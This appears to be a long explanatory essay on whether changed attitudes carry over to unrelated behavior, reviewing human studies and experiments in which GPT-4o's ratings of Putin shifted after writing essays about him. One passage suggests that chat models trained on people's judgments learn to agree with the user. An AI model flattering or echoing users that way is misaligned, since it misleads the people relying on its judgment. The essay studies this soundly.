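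It is better to measure the attitude several times, including close to when the behavior happens, and to measure the control group each time. The same is true for a language model, except that the measurements are separated by amounts of text instead of time. But stating an opinion can make it easier to recall and more stable, so repeated questions can affect the attitude being measured. A researcher can check for this by surveying some commuters on the first day and again after two months, and others only after two months. If the two groups differ at two months, the first survey has changed the commuters' opinions.

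## Does a changed attitude reach unrelated behavior?

Suppose a leaflet persuades Maria that the city should spend more on its buses. In the following week, she could sign a petition for bus lanes, which concerns the same issue. She could start recycling, which is a related issue if she thinks of both buses and recycling as good for the environment. She could also proofread a colleague's sales report, which has nothing to do with the leaflet. Researchers have described effects on all three kinds of action as effects on "other" behavior, but only an effect on the proofreading would be carryover. The proofreading is also the only one of the three that resembles the unrelated jobs researchers now give language models.

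An attitude needs to be compatible with an act to affect it, which is a reason to expect that a changed attitude will have little effect on proofreading. Most of the research is about acts like the petition and the recycling, and much of it starts from something people did rather than from an attitude that somebody changed.

### A sign on the lawn

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, sent someone to homes in Palo Alto, California, to ask for a small favor. The visitor asked some residents to display a small sign and others to sign a petition. The sign or petition supported either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person from a different organization asked each resident to accept a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. A control group heard only this second request.

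| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| Small sign for safe driving | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Petition for safe driving | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Small sign for a beautiful California | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Petition for a beautiful California | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| None | 4 of 24 (17%) |

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. The fourth row is the surprising one, because the petition and the lawn sign involved different causes and different tasks, and a stranger made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small favor come to see themselves as people who help good causes and take action.

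But the groups were small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between 47 and 17 percent runs from about 4 to 58 percentage points. The two requests were also similar. In both, a volunteer came to the door and asked for help with a civic campaign. Freedman and Fraser did not try to change the residents' attitudes or measure them. Their outcome was whether residents agreed to a sign, which was never put up.

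Later studies found much smaller effects. The results in the first and fourth rows correspond to an *r* of about .59 and .33, while the meta-analyses of the 1980s found an average between roughly .10 and .20. An *r* of .15 corresponds, for example, to the difference between 42 and 57 percent of people agreeing. In one of those meta-analyses, Beaman and colleagues (1983) noted that nearly half the studies had found no effect or one in the wrong direction. The effect also seems to depend on the request serving a good cause. When Reingen and Kernan (1979) tried the technique with a commercial request for information, compliance did not differ significantly between people who had received a first request and people who had not.

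A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Requests*, suggests that the first favor may create either trust in the person who asked or commitment to the cause. Neither explanation covers the fourth row, where both the person and the cause had changed. Freedman and Fraser's explanation, that people act on what they believe about themselves, does cover it, and a field experiment on donations gives it some support. In Kraut's (1973) *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, some donors were told that they were charitable, and some people who refused to give were told that they were uncharitable. When a canvasser for a second charity came later, the donors labeled charitable gave more than unlabeled donors, and the refusers labeled uncharitable gave less than unlabeled refusers. Both requests were for charity, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label affects unrelated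 behavior.

### Making people dissatisfied with their values

The psychologist Milton Rokeach thought that changing one value, a general standard such as freedom or equality, would change many of a person's attitudes and behaviors. In his theory, a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and the values shape both attitudes and behavior.

In Rokeach's experiments at Michigan State University, students ranked 18 values by importance. The experimental group then saw a table of how other students had ranked them, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The accompanying text suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. A second table showed that opponents of civil rights demonstrations ranked equality especially low, and the text raised the question of whether such people were indifferent to the freedom of others. The students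 compared these results with their own rankings. Rokeach expected some of them to feel dissatisfied with themselves and to change their values to remove the feeling. The control group only ranked the values.

The table shows the average changes in Rokeach's 1971 report, with the control group's in parentheses. Changes in a value's rank are measured in places on the list of 18, and positive numbers mean that a value became more important or an attitude more favorable.

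| | Three weeks | Three to five months | 15 to 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.91 (0.68) | 2.30 (0.71) | 2.68 (0.32) |
| Freedom | 1.48 (0.20) | 1.16 (0.21) | 1.59 (0.22) |
| Attitude toward civil rights | −0.46 (−0.69) | 2.09 (0.20) | 2.79 (0.86) |

Rokeach also measured behavior. Three to five months after the session, and again about a year later, the students received a letter from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organization, inviting them to join for a dollar. Nothing in the letter connected it with the experiment. About a quarter of the experimental group responded to one of the letters by joining or asking for information, compared with about a tenth of the control group. Nearly two years after the session, experimental students at one of the colleges were about twice as likely as control students to have enrolled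 in courses on ethnic relations.

Few persuasion experiments can show a difference in real behavior after more than a year, and fewer still after a session of less than an hour. The order of the changes in the table also fits the theory, because the values changed within three weeks and the attitude only later. Attrition is not a serious problem. Between the second and third measurements, the experimental group shrank from 197 to 176 and the control group from 169 to 147, and the letters went to students whether or not they filled out later questionnaires.

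The explanation is more doubtful than the result. If students had felt accused of caring too much about their own freedom, some should have moved freedom down the list, but on average they moved it up. The table had just shown them that their fellow students ranked freedom first, so they may have been conforming. It is also odd that the amount of change in Rokeach's studies did not depend on whether people thought the information valid or accepted the interpretation of their values, as Bardi and Goodwin point out in *The Dual Route to Value Change*. They also argue that a single challenge to a value should normally have only a temporary effect, because people return to their old priorities once they stop thinking about the matter. A change lasts when similar challenges keep coming. Students at an American university around 1970 would have met arguments about civil rights constantly, and the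 session may have made them more receptive to those arguments.

Joining the NAACP concerns the same issue as the text. Rokeach showed that a brief challenge can influence several acts concerning race over a long period, but he did not show that it changed unrelated behavior, such as how students treated their roommates or did their chemistry homework.

### The Great American Values Test

In February 1979, Rokeach and two colleagues, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube, used the method on television. *The Great American Values Test*, a half-hour program, told viewers how Americans ranked their values and invited them to compare their own rankings. It aimed to make viewers rank equality, freedom and a world of beauty higher. All three network stations in the Tri-Cities area of eastern Washington carried it at the same time, but the stations in Yakima, about 80 miles away, did not.

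Two to three months later, residents of both places received letters asking them to donate to recreation for Black children, women's athletics and environmental protection. People who had watched the whole program without interruption gave several times as much as those who had not.

Donating costs money, and the causes are more varied than in the student experiments, although each still matched a value that the program had promoted. The comparison between viewers and non-viewers is weak because nobody was assigned to watch, and people who chose to watch half an hour about equality and natural beauty may be more likely to give to such causes anyway. Comparing uninterrupted with interrupted viewers helps a little, because both groups had tuned in, but bored viewers are more likely to answer the telephone. Comparing the cities avoids this self-selection, but with only one city on each side,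 any local difference in wealth, politics or news could explain a difference in donations. The researchers could also measure changes in values only among people who returned a questionnaire, and those people are more likely to answer a letter asking for money.

### Neighboring and opposing values

A theory that says which other values will change, and in which direction, is easier to test. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Values with compatible aims, such as helping friends and protecting the environment, lie close together. Those with conflicting aims, such as helping others and getting ahead of them, lie on opposite sides. A rough way to write the prediction is

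change in another value = change in the target value × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two values on the circle. The cosine is close to 1 for neighbors, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. If an argument makes Maria care more about other people's welfare, she should also care somewhat more about nature and somewhat less about wealth, while her love of adventure should stay about the same.

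Maio and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, found this pattern in their first experiment, where they used a version of Rokeach's method to change one set of values. Compatible values became more important, opposing values became less important, and values at right angles to the changed set did not change.

Their other experiments measured behavior. Bringing security to mind led people to tidy up more and show less curiosity, while bringing self-direction to mind had the opposite effect. In the last experiment, people reminded of achievement solved more of a puzzle and helped the experimenter less, while those reminded of benevolence solved less and helped more. Solving a puzzle has no obvious connection to kindness, so this result comes closer to an effect on unrelated behavior than anything in Rokeach's studies.

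But the researchers had only reminded these people of a value, a procedure called priming, and had not changed how much they cared about it. In the one experiment that did change values, the researchers didn't measure behavior. Many well-known demonstrations that priming affects behavior have also failed in larger replications, and where priming works, the effect may be brief. For example, Bardi and Goodwin describe bilingual Chinese participants who answered a questionnaire in English and gave individualistic values a higher priority than those who answered in Chinese. Any effect of the language on what they cared about is unlikely to have lasted after they finished the questionnaire.

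Changing a value can also change an attitude indirectly. *Attitudes and Attitude Change* (Albarracin and Shavitt, 2018) describes research by Blankenship and colleagues in which messages about the value of equality reduced support for affirmative action more than direct attacks on the policy did. People ready to defend the policy may not have noticed that a message about a more general value also threatened it.

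### From one attitude to another

A change in attitude toward one thing can also spread to similar things. In 2015 Glaser and colleagues proposed a model of lateral attitude change, in which a message about one thing changes how people evaluate other things linked to it in memory. Linne (2024) gives the example of a dealer praising an electric car. A persuaded customer may also think better of other electric cars, and perhaps of bicycles and buses. Glaser and colleagues call this generalization. A customer who distrusts the dealer may refuse to think better of the car but still like buses more, because the reason for refusing has nothing to do with buses. They call this displacement.

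Displacement would matter to anyone testing for effects on other behavior, because a researcher who checked only the targeted attitude would find no change and see no reason to look further.

Linne tested it with 124 students in Germany, who graded a mediocre essay on a scale from 1.0 (best) to 4.0 (lowest pass). They then learned that a professor had given it either 1.0 or 3.7. They graded it again, then graded a second essay, supposedly by another student.

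| Average grade | Professor gave the first essay 1.0 | Professor gave it 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First essay, all students | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| Second essay, all students | 1.90 | 2.32 |
| First essay, students who kept their grade | 2.43 | 2.51 |
| Second essay, students who kept their grade | 1.88 | 2.37 |

Nearly half the students changed their grades, although Linne had expected all of them to reject the professor's extreme grades, and the overall result was generalization. Among the 65 who did not change, the professor's grade had no effect on how they graded the first essay but clearly affected how they graded the second (*d* = 0.73), as displacement predicts.

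The results from those 65 students can be explained more simply. They had already written down a grade and may not have wanted to contradict themselves. They could still learn from the professor's mark how strictly the department graded, and apply that standard to the second essay without admitting a mistake about the first. Under the model, these students should also have shown a change toward the first essay on a speeded test of automatic associations, and they did not. Earlier attempts to produce displacement had little success either. *Lateral attitude change* (Linne, Glaser and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with 471 people, and only the third gave any support for displacement. The evidence for generalization is much stronger, but it concerns objects as similar as two student essays.

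Attitudes toward dissimilar things can be correlated because some people like things more readily than others do, even if changing one attitude doesn't change the rest. Albarracin and Shavitt describe a 16-item scale on which people rate such things as taxidermy, cold showers and soccer. Those who liked more of these also liked an unfamiliar microwave oven more, and reported doing more things in a typical week. If Maria likes buses, microwaves and cold showers, we cannot infer that persuading Tom to like buses would improve his opinion of the other two.

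### Does one green act lead to another?

Governments would like people who start recycling to go on to save electricity and support a carbon tax. When one such act affects another, researchers call the effect behavioral spillover, which can be positive or negative.

*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki et al., 2019) pooled 22 studies in which an intervention promoted one environmental act and researchers then measured another. People's intentions to perform the second act rose slightly, but their actual behavior hardly changed and, if anything, declined a little. Spillover was more likely to be positive when the two acts were similar and when the intervention appealed to people's own reasons for acting.

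An average near zero could mean that spillover almost never happens, or that opposite effects cancel out, as they would if half the interventions raised the other behavior by 0.3 standard deviations and half lowered it by 0.3. The pooled studies were too few and too different to settle which is closer to the truth, but *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour* (Evans and colleagues, 2013) suggests that the reasons people are given for the first behavior may matter. Participants in this experiment read about the benefits of sharing car journeys and later had a sheet of paper to throw away. Those who had read only environmental reasons were more likely to recycle it than those who had read that car-sharing saves money. Participants who had read both kinds of reasons were no more likely to recycle it than a control group.

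All the readers had received arguments for the same act, but the reason they were given influenced their recycling, as we would expect if a value connects the two acts. This suggests that a commuter who takes the bus to save money will not necessarily do anything else for the environment. The experiment was small and took place within one session, so the readers may simply have been thinking about the environment at the time.

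### When a good deed excuses a bad one

Research on negative spillover includes work on moral licensing, the idea that a good act, or a reminder of one's good character, makes people feel free to behave worse afterwards. In a 2001 study by Monin and Miller, stating an opinion was enough to produce this effect. Men who had been given the chance to reject crudely sexist statements were later more willing to say that a job would suit a man better than a woman.

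Some of the best-known results involve behavior that had little to do with the original act. In an experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), people who wrote a story about themselves using words such as "generous" then offered an average of $1.07 to charity. Those who used neutral words offered $2.71, and those who used words such as "selfish" offered $5.30. Mazar and Zhong (2010) reported that students who had bought environmentally friendly products in an online store were more likely to lie and steal in a later task than students who had bought conventional ones.

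Neither result has replicated well. Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to repeat experiments by Sachdeva's group and did not find the effect. Urban and colleagues (2019) tried three times to repeat the link between green shopping and cheating and did not find it either.

The meta-analyses support a similar conclusion after correction for publication bias. Blanken and colleagues (2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31. The studies averaged about 81 people, or 40 in each of two groups. A study of that size has less than a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, so most of the published studies should have been nonsignificant if they were a fair sample. Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalyzed the data with methods that try to correct for missing negative results and got estimates between −0.05 and 0.18. The estimates differ because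 the unpublished results are unknown. The true average effect is probably small and may be zero, although licensing could still occur in particular situations, such as when other people are watching and have seen the good deed.

### Which explanations predict a direction?

Most of these findings have several possible explanations. These explanations predict different results for Maria's proofreading, which is unrelated to buses.

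| What might carry over | Effect on other acts | Effect on proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| A shared value | More acts that serve it, fewer that serve an opposing one | None, unless the value also applies to the work |
| A new view of oneself | More acts that fit it | Better if she now sees herself as conscientious, none if as a bus supporter |
| A need for consistency | Removes conflicts the person notices | None |
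| Links between attitudes | Same direction for similar things, weaker with distance | None |
| Moral license | Worse behavior after good | Worse, if careless work seems like a moral lapse |
| Mood | Depends on the mood | Better or worse, whichever side she was persuaded to take |
| General activation | More activity of any kind | Perhaps faster or longer work, not necessarily better |
| Readiness to comply | More agreement to requests | She agrees to do it, with no prediction about quality |

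Shared values allow the clearest predictions, but only when a value connects the two acts. A researcher who expects an effect on proofreading has to name the value in advance. Otherwise, the researcher could explain any result afterward, by citing conscientiousness if the participant does well or a preference for the common good over paperwork if the participant does badly.

Self-perception theory has the same weakness. A bus supporter who signs a petition may conclude that she cares about buses, that she cares about the environment, or that she is a public-spirited person, and each conclusion would affect a wider range of her behavior than the one before. Kraut avoided this problem by telling people what to conclude. Consistency theories are more restrictive. Festinger's requires two beliefs or acts to conflict, and Rokeach's requires the person to become dissatisfied with her own behavior.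 Proofreading a report well doesn't conflict with either supporting or opposing buses.

Mood, activation and compliance can affect almost any behavior, whatever the content of the new attitude, so they are the most likely explanations when behavior on a truly unrelated task changes. In a study by Isen and Levin (1972), 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a pay phone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had not. If finding a dime can make people more helpful, a pleasant conversation about buses could too, though later attempts to replicate the study had mixed results.

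The evidence on activation is also uncertain. Albarracin and Shavitt describe experiments in which words such as "go" gave people a vague goal of being active, while words such as "rest" had the opposite effect. When people then expected a persuasive message, those who had seen the active words reported their existing attitudes on its topic faster and changed their minds less. Albarracin and Shavitt note that some of these experiments were too small to be reliable. The active words also did not favor one side of an issue, so any effect on later work would be on its amount or speed.

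An experiment can separate such general effects from effects of the attitude by persuading people in both directions. Suppose that one group of commuters reads arguments for more bus spending, another reads equally engaging arguments against it, and a third reads about something neutral. All of them then proofread the same report. Let F, A and N be the average numbers of errors that the three groups find. Then

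general effect = (F + A) / 2 − N

effect of direction = (F − A) / 2

Suppose the three groups find 23, 22 and 20 errors. Reading either set of arguments then raised the score by 2.5 on average, and the side people were persuaded to take moved it only 0.5 above or below that average. Someone who compared only the first and third groups would see a difference of 3 errors and could easily attribute all of it to liking buses.

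## Is the change real or a response to the experiment?

Comparing commuters who read arguments for the buses with commuters who read arguments against them removes the general effects of reading, but both groups may still give the answers they think the researcher wants. Someone who reads a leaflet praising the buses and then receives a questionnaire about them can guess that the researcher hopes for favorable answers, and someone who reads the opposing leaflet can guess the opposite. If both groups answer accordingly, the results will look as if each leaflet had persuaded its readers.

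### The good subject

Around 1960 Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, wanted to know whether people obey more under hypnosis than when awake. He needed a task that people would refuse when awake, but *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) reports that he could not find one. In one trial, the experimenter gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits with 224 additions to do on each, took away the volunteer's watch and promised to return eventually. The volunteers were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In another, volunteers had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still worked for hours. They later said they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

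These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, but they suggest that people in an experiment look for its purpose and try to serve it. Orne called such a person a "good subject" and the cues to the purpose "demand characteristics". The cues include campus rumors, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, Orne remarked that even the dullest student knows the researcher expects a change if a questionnaire comes both before and after a leaflet.

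Most of this is not deliberate pretense. Orne also suspected that cues influence people most when they convey the experiment's purpose without making it obvious, because people who become fully aware of the expected answer may overcorrect in trying to be honest. Such cues can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

The wish to please a researcher is more likely to distort questionnaire answers than behavior. Maria can tick a higher number with no effort, but riding the bus for a month takes a good deal of it, and she has no reason to do that for the researcher if she doesn't know anyone is counting. This may explain some of the gap between attitude change and behavior change in the pooled health experiments.

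### How large is the problem?

Researchers can measure demand effects by deliberately telling participants what the experiment is expected to show. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) did this while repeating five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants. One design varied whether the name on a résumé suggested that the applicant was white, and another varied whether a hypothetical country was a democracy. Telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected did not change the effects, and even offering them money to respond as expected did not consistently change them.

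Economists have used a similar method to estimate limits on how much participants change their behavior to suit the experimenter. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, ran eleven standard laboratory games with around 19,000 participants. They pushed some players toward a higher choice and others toward a lower one, assuming that behavior without a push lies between the two. The weak push told players what the researchers expected, and the strong push asked them to choose that way as a favor. In the version published in 2018, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations with the weak push and about 0.6 with the strong one.

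Few experimenters openly ask participants to produce a particular result, so the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary studies. It is small compared with the average attitude change of 0.47 in the pooled health experiments, but it would matter in a test of carryover, where the true effect could easily be 0.1 or less.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, a review of the economists' work, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand. Psychologists have more reason for concern. Nicholas Coles and colleagues later pooled experiments in which researchers had varied what they told participants about the hypothesis. On average, participants' responses shifted toward the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the effect varied widely between studies and sometimes went in the opposite direction, as Orne had suspected it might.

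A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays a less reassuring explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's result from the researcher Gaurav Sood. People who take online surveys for small payments may read so carelessly that they miss the hint about the hypothesis. If so, we can learn little from the result about attentive students in a laboratory, and even less about a language model, which is unlikely to skim its instructions as a bored person might.

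### Three remedies

One remedy is to present the persuasion and the outcome measure as separate studies. Rokeach did this by having the NAACP's invitation arrive months after the session on values, with nothing to connect the two. The researcher then has to check whether participants saw a connection, usually by asking them at the end what they thought the study was about. Orne warned that this questioning can lead to a "pact of ignorance". A participant who admits guessing the purpose may spoil the experiment, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data, so neither pursues the matter.

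Another approach is to disguise the outcome measure so that people don't notice it. In the car-sharing experiment, for example, one measure was how participants threw away a sheet of paper. But inconspicuous measures are often crude, and how someone throws away a single sheet of paper is weak evidence of their concern for the environment.

The third remedy deals with the questionnaire given before the persuasion. In 1949, the American psychologist Richard Solomon proposed dividing people at random into four groups and giving the first questionnaire to only two of them. The ratings below are invented.

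| Group | First questionnaire | Leaflet | Rating of the buses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 6.0 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 4.5 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 5.0 |
| 4 | No | No | 4.5 |

The leaflet raised the rating by 1.5 points (6.0 − 4.5) among people who answered the first questionnaire, but by only 0.5 among the others. The questionnaire had no effect by itself, since groups 2 and 4 gave the same rating, but it tripled the effect of the leaflet. A bus company that puts the leaflet through people's doors should expect the smaller effect. This design cannot establish why the questionnaire mattered. It may have given away the study's purpose or just made people read the leaflet more carefully.

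Few researchers use all four groups, because the comparison needs many people. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of *s*, the leaflet's average effect has a standard error of *s* / √*n*. The difference between its effects with and without the questionnaire has a standard error twice as large, 2*s* / √*n*. A researcher therefore needs four times as many participants to detect a difference as large as the average effect as to detect the average effect itself.

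In 2021 the political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded that worries about asking twice were largely unfounded and recommended doing it whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. By January 2025 other works had cited the 2021 article 198 times, 88 of them only to justify a repeated-measures design.

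### When the question changes the act

A question can also change what people do. In a study published in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. About half said yes. When they were asked a few days later, 31 percent agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had made no prediction. Psychologists call this the question-behavior effect. Sherman's result was unusually large. Two meta-analyses from 2016, by Wood and colleagues and by Wilding and colleagues, put the average effect size at 0.24 and 0.14.

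If all the commuters answer the same questions, the effect of being asked usually cancels out when the two groups are compared. It doesn't cancel out if the question affects people who read the leaflet differently from those who didn't. The leaflet may have mildly persuaded Maria, who then says yes when asked whether she will take the bus next week and feels bound by her answer. The leaflet's measured effect would then include trips that needed both the leaflet and the question.

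When a language model is asked for its stance, its answer stays in its context and can influence all the text that follows. The experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation, then asking for the model's stance in one copy and assigning the job in the other. Unlike two groups of commuters, the two copies are identical up to that point.

### One dollar for a lie

Psychologists recently tested a language model with an experiment they have run on people for more than sixty years. It is based on Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict, and change one or the other to relieve the discomfort. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is harmful. The rational response is to quit, but the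 smoker is more likely to doubt the evidence or recall a grandmother who smoked all her life and reached 90.

In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards an interviewer, supposedly from a separate survey by the psychology department, asked all the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but that $1 left the students with a conflict, which they resolved by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

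Simple demand effects explain this result poorly. A student trying to guess the hypothesis would probably expect the larger payment to work better, and the interview did not appear to be part of the experiment. But each group had only 20 students.

Psychologists call this procedure induced compliance. From the 1960s they mostly had participants write an essay against their own view instead of telling a lie, and varied how much choice participants had instead of how much they were paid. In the high-choice condition the experimenter stresses that participants are free to refuse, while in the low-choice condition the experimenter just tells them to write the essay. People who believe they chose to write it can't blame the experimenter, so the theory predicts that their attitudes will change more. In 1983 Croyle and Cooper found a difference of 2.40 standard deviations in this direction, with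 ten students in each group.

### The same essay in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated Croyle and Cooper's experiment with 4,898 students in 19 countries. In most laboratories, the students wrote arguments for raising their tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee.

The researchers used several of the remedies above. All but two laboratories asked about tuition at least a week before the session, among questions on other student matters. The session began with an unrelated task that the experimenters presented as the main study. The experimenter knew whether a student had high or low choice, but not whether a student with high choice was writing about tuition or on a neutral topic. Afterwards three raters read the students' guesses about the study's purpose, and the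 researchers excluded 411 students who seemed to have understood it.

| Average on a scale from 1 to 9 | Tuition, high choice | Tuition, low choice | Neutral topic, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

Writing in favor of the increase made students somewhat less opposed to it than writing on a neutral topic did (*d* = 0.26). Choice made no difference (*d* = −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04), although students in the high-choice group felt freer.

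Critics replied that the low-choice group had felt too free. Its average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale, perhaps because modern consent forms remind participants that they may leave. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this is possible, but they found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their low-choice groups had felt even freer. Most of the earlier studies had fewer than 25 people in each condition, so they could detect only large effects. Another group of critics reanalyzed the data and found that the freer students who wrote about tuition had felt, the more their attitudes had changed. This correlation doesn't show that feeling free caused the change, because students with strong views may have felt less free and also been less likely to change their attitudes.

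The small effect of writing the essay has several possible causes. Essay writers felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group, as dissonance theory predicts, but the theory does not explain why those who felt worst ended up least favorable to the fee increase. Some students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Demand may also have contributed, since a student who has just written three paragraphs in favor of higher fees might feel that the committee does not want the answer "strongly disagree."

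### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the essay procedure on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In 150 separate conversations, they asked for an essay of about 600 words that either praised Vladimir Putin, criticized him or explained the normal distribution. They then introduced an "unrelated task" and asked GPT to rate Putin's overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They told it to give its "true perceptions" based on its broad knowledge and not to rely on the earlier task. They asked each question in its own copy of the conversation so that no answer could influence another. GPT rated Putin higher after praising him and lower after criticizing him.

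Their second study, with 900 conversations, added a comparison between high and low choice. In the high-choice condition, the researchers told GPT that it could "freely choose" which essay to write, but that they already had some of one kind and needed more of the other. In the low-choice condition, they told GPT which essay it must write and added that they insisted. The table gives GPT's average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average.

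| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Measured against the matching control group, choice increased the essay's effect on Putin's ratings by about a third in both directions. The favorable essay raised the rating by 0.95 without choice and 1.24 with it, and the critical essay lowered it by 0.81 and 1.09. Without the control comparison, choice appears to matter much more for the favorable essay (*d* = 0.98) than for the critical one (*d* = 0.25), because the choice wording also raised Putin's ratings slightly in the control conversations, where the essay had nothing to do with him.

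Lehr and colleagues report a *d* of up to 4.18 between the two kinds of essay and call the effects enormous by human standards. The comparison with humans is misleading because people differ widely in what they think of Putin, while repeated runs of one model differ only by chance and by small variations between days and accounts. For example, a 0.6-point shift in the average rating gives a *d* of 2 if the standard deviation across runs is 0.3 points, but a *d* of 0.4 if the standard deviation across people is 1.5 points.

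The study also had many demand characteristics. The first message said that the researchers were preparing materials for a study. The task presented as unrelated was also about Putin, and telling GPT to ignore the essay drew attention to it. Developers also train chat models on people's judgments of their answers, which can teach the models to agree with the user. A user who requests an essay praising Putin might like him. Lehr and colleagues recognized this danger and included the instruction to ignore the essay to reduce it.

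However, a tendency to please the user does not easily explain why GPT's ratings moved more when it was given a choice. The no-choice instruction, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin", is a stronger sign of what the user wants than the remark in the choice condition that the researchers are short of positive essays. If GPT had merely followed the user's apparent opinion, its ratings should have moved more without choice.

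### Context, imitation or something like a self?

The simplest explanation for the shift is that GPT continued in the same vein as the text it already had, since a page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may account for some of the effect, especially the shift without choice. But they argue that this mechanism should produce the same shift whether or not GPT had a choice. They therefore take the effect of choice as evidence of a functional counterpart of the human self, meaning that GPT answers as if it had a self to be consistent with. They don't mean that GPT is conscious.

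Context can have a larger effect than the argument implies, because it includes the offer of a choice as well as the essay. A reader learns little about Maria's opinion of the buses from a letter praising them if her boss ordered her to write it, and more if she chose that side herself. A model trained to predict human writing has many examples of both situations in its training data, so it should predict a more favorable opinion after the freely chosen letter.

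Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that context is not a rival to the other explanations, because everything a model does in a conversation works through its context, and that small changes in wording or formatting often alter a model's output in ways that nobody would attribute to a self. They also repeated the first study three times, and in some conversations the user, rather than GPT, supplied the essay. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position whoever had written it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT was changing its opinions to match its own conduct.

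In their critique, Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay but not whether the model had a choice, so they did not test the result that the claim about a self depends on. Their claim that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's is also doubtful as a general statement, because a chat model's context labels who wrote what, and developers train the model to treat the two differently. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had described mimicry of dissonance, not sentience, and presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

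GPT may also have been imitating published psychology. Its training text surely included many accounts of induced compliance, and the researchers used a standard instruction from human experiments, including the claim that they were short of one kind of essay. GPT could have produced the expected result without anything like dissonance, as a psychology student might after recognizing the procedure.

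The multilab replication makes this reading more plausible. It was the largest study of people, and choice had no effect on its 4,898 students. GPT's answers were therefore closer to the textbook account of people than to the students' results, which appeared after OpenAI had collected most of GPT-4o's training data. But in the textbook account, attitudes hardly move without choice, and GPT's moved a great deal. Imitation of the textbooks could explain the extra third, but not the rest of the change.

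The replication also weakens the third reading, that the model has something that functions like human self-consistency. Lehr and colleagues treat sensitivity to choice as a mark of the human self. If people don't reliably show it in this procedure, finding it in a model is poor evidence that the model resembles them. Lehr and colleagues did test whether differences in the essays' quality or favorability explained the effect of choice. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated the 600 essays about Putin on both, and controlling for its ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect. The ratings may still miss differences in wording that affect later text.

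A better experiment would vary both choice and authorship. If choice increased the shift only when GPT had written the essay, the result would favor self-consistency, although a good predictor of human writing might show the same pattern. If choice also increased the shift when someone else had written the essay, the effect could be explained without a self. To test for imitation, researchers could use a procedure that no textbook describes, or adapt one of Orne's controls, in which people hear about an experiment without taking part and say how they would respond. Researchers could give the procedure to a fresh run of the model and ask it to predict the result. A correct prediction would show that the model had the information needed to imitate the human response, but not that it had done so.

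Until someone does this, the best explanation seems to be context combined with learned patterns of human writing, because together they account for both the large shift without choice and the smaller additional shift with choice.

### Models that recognize a test

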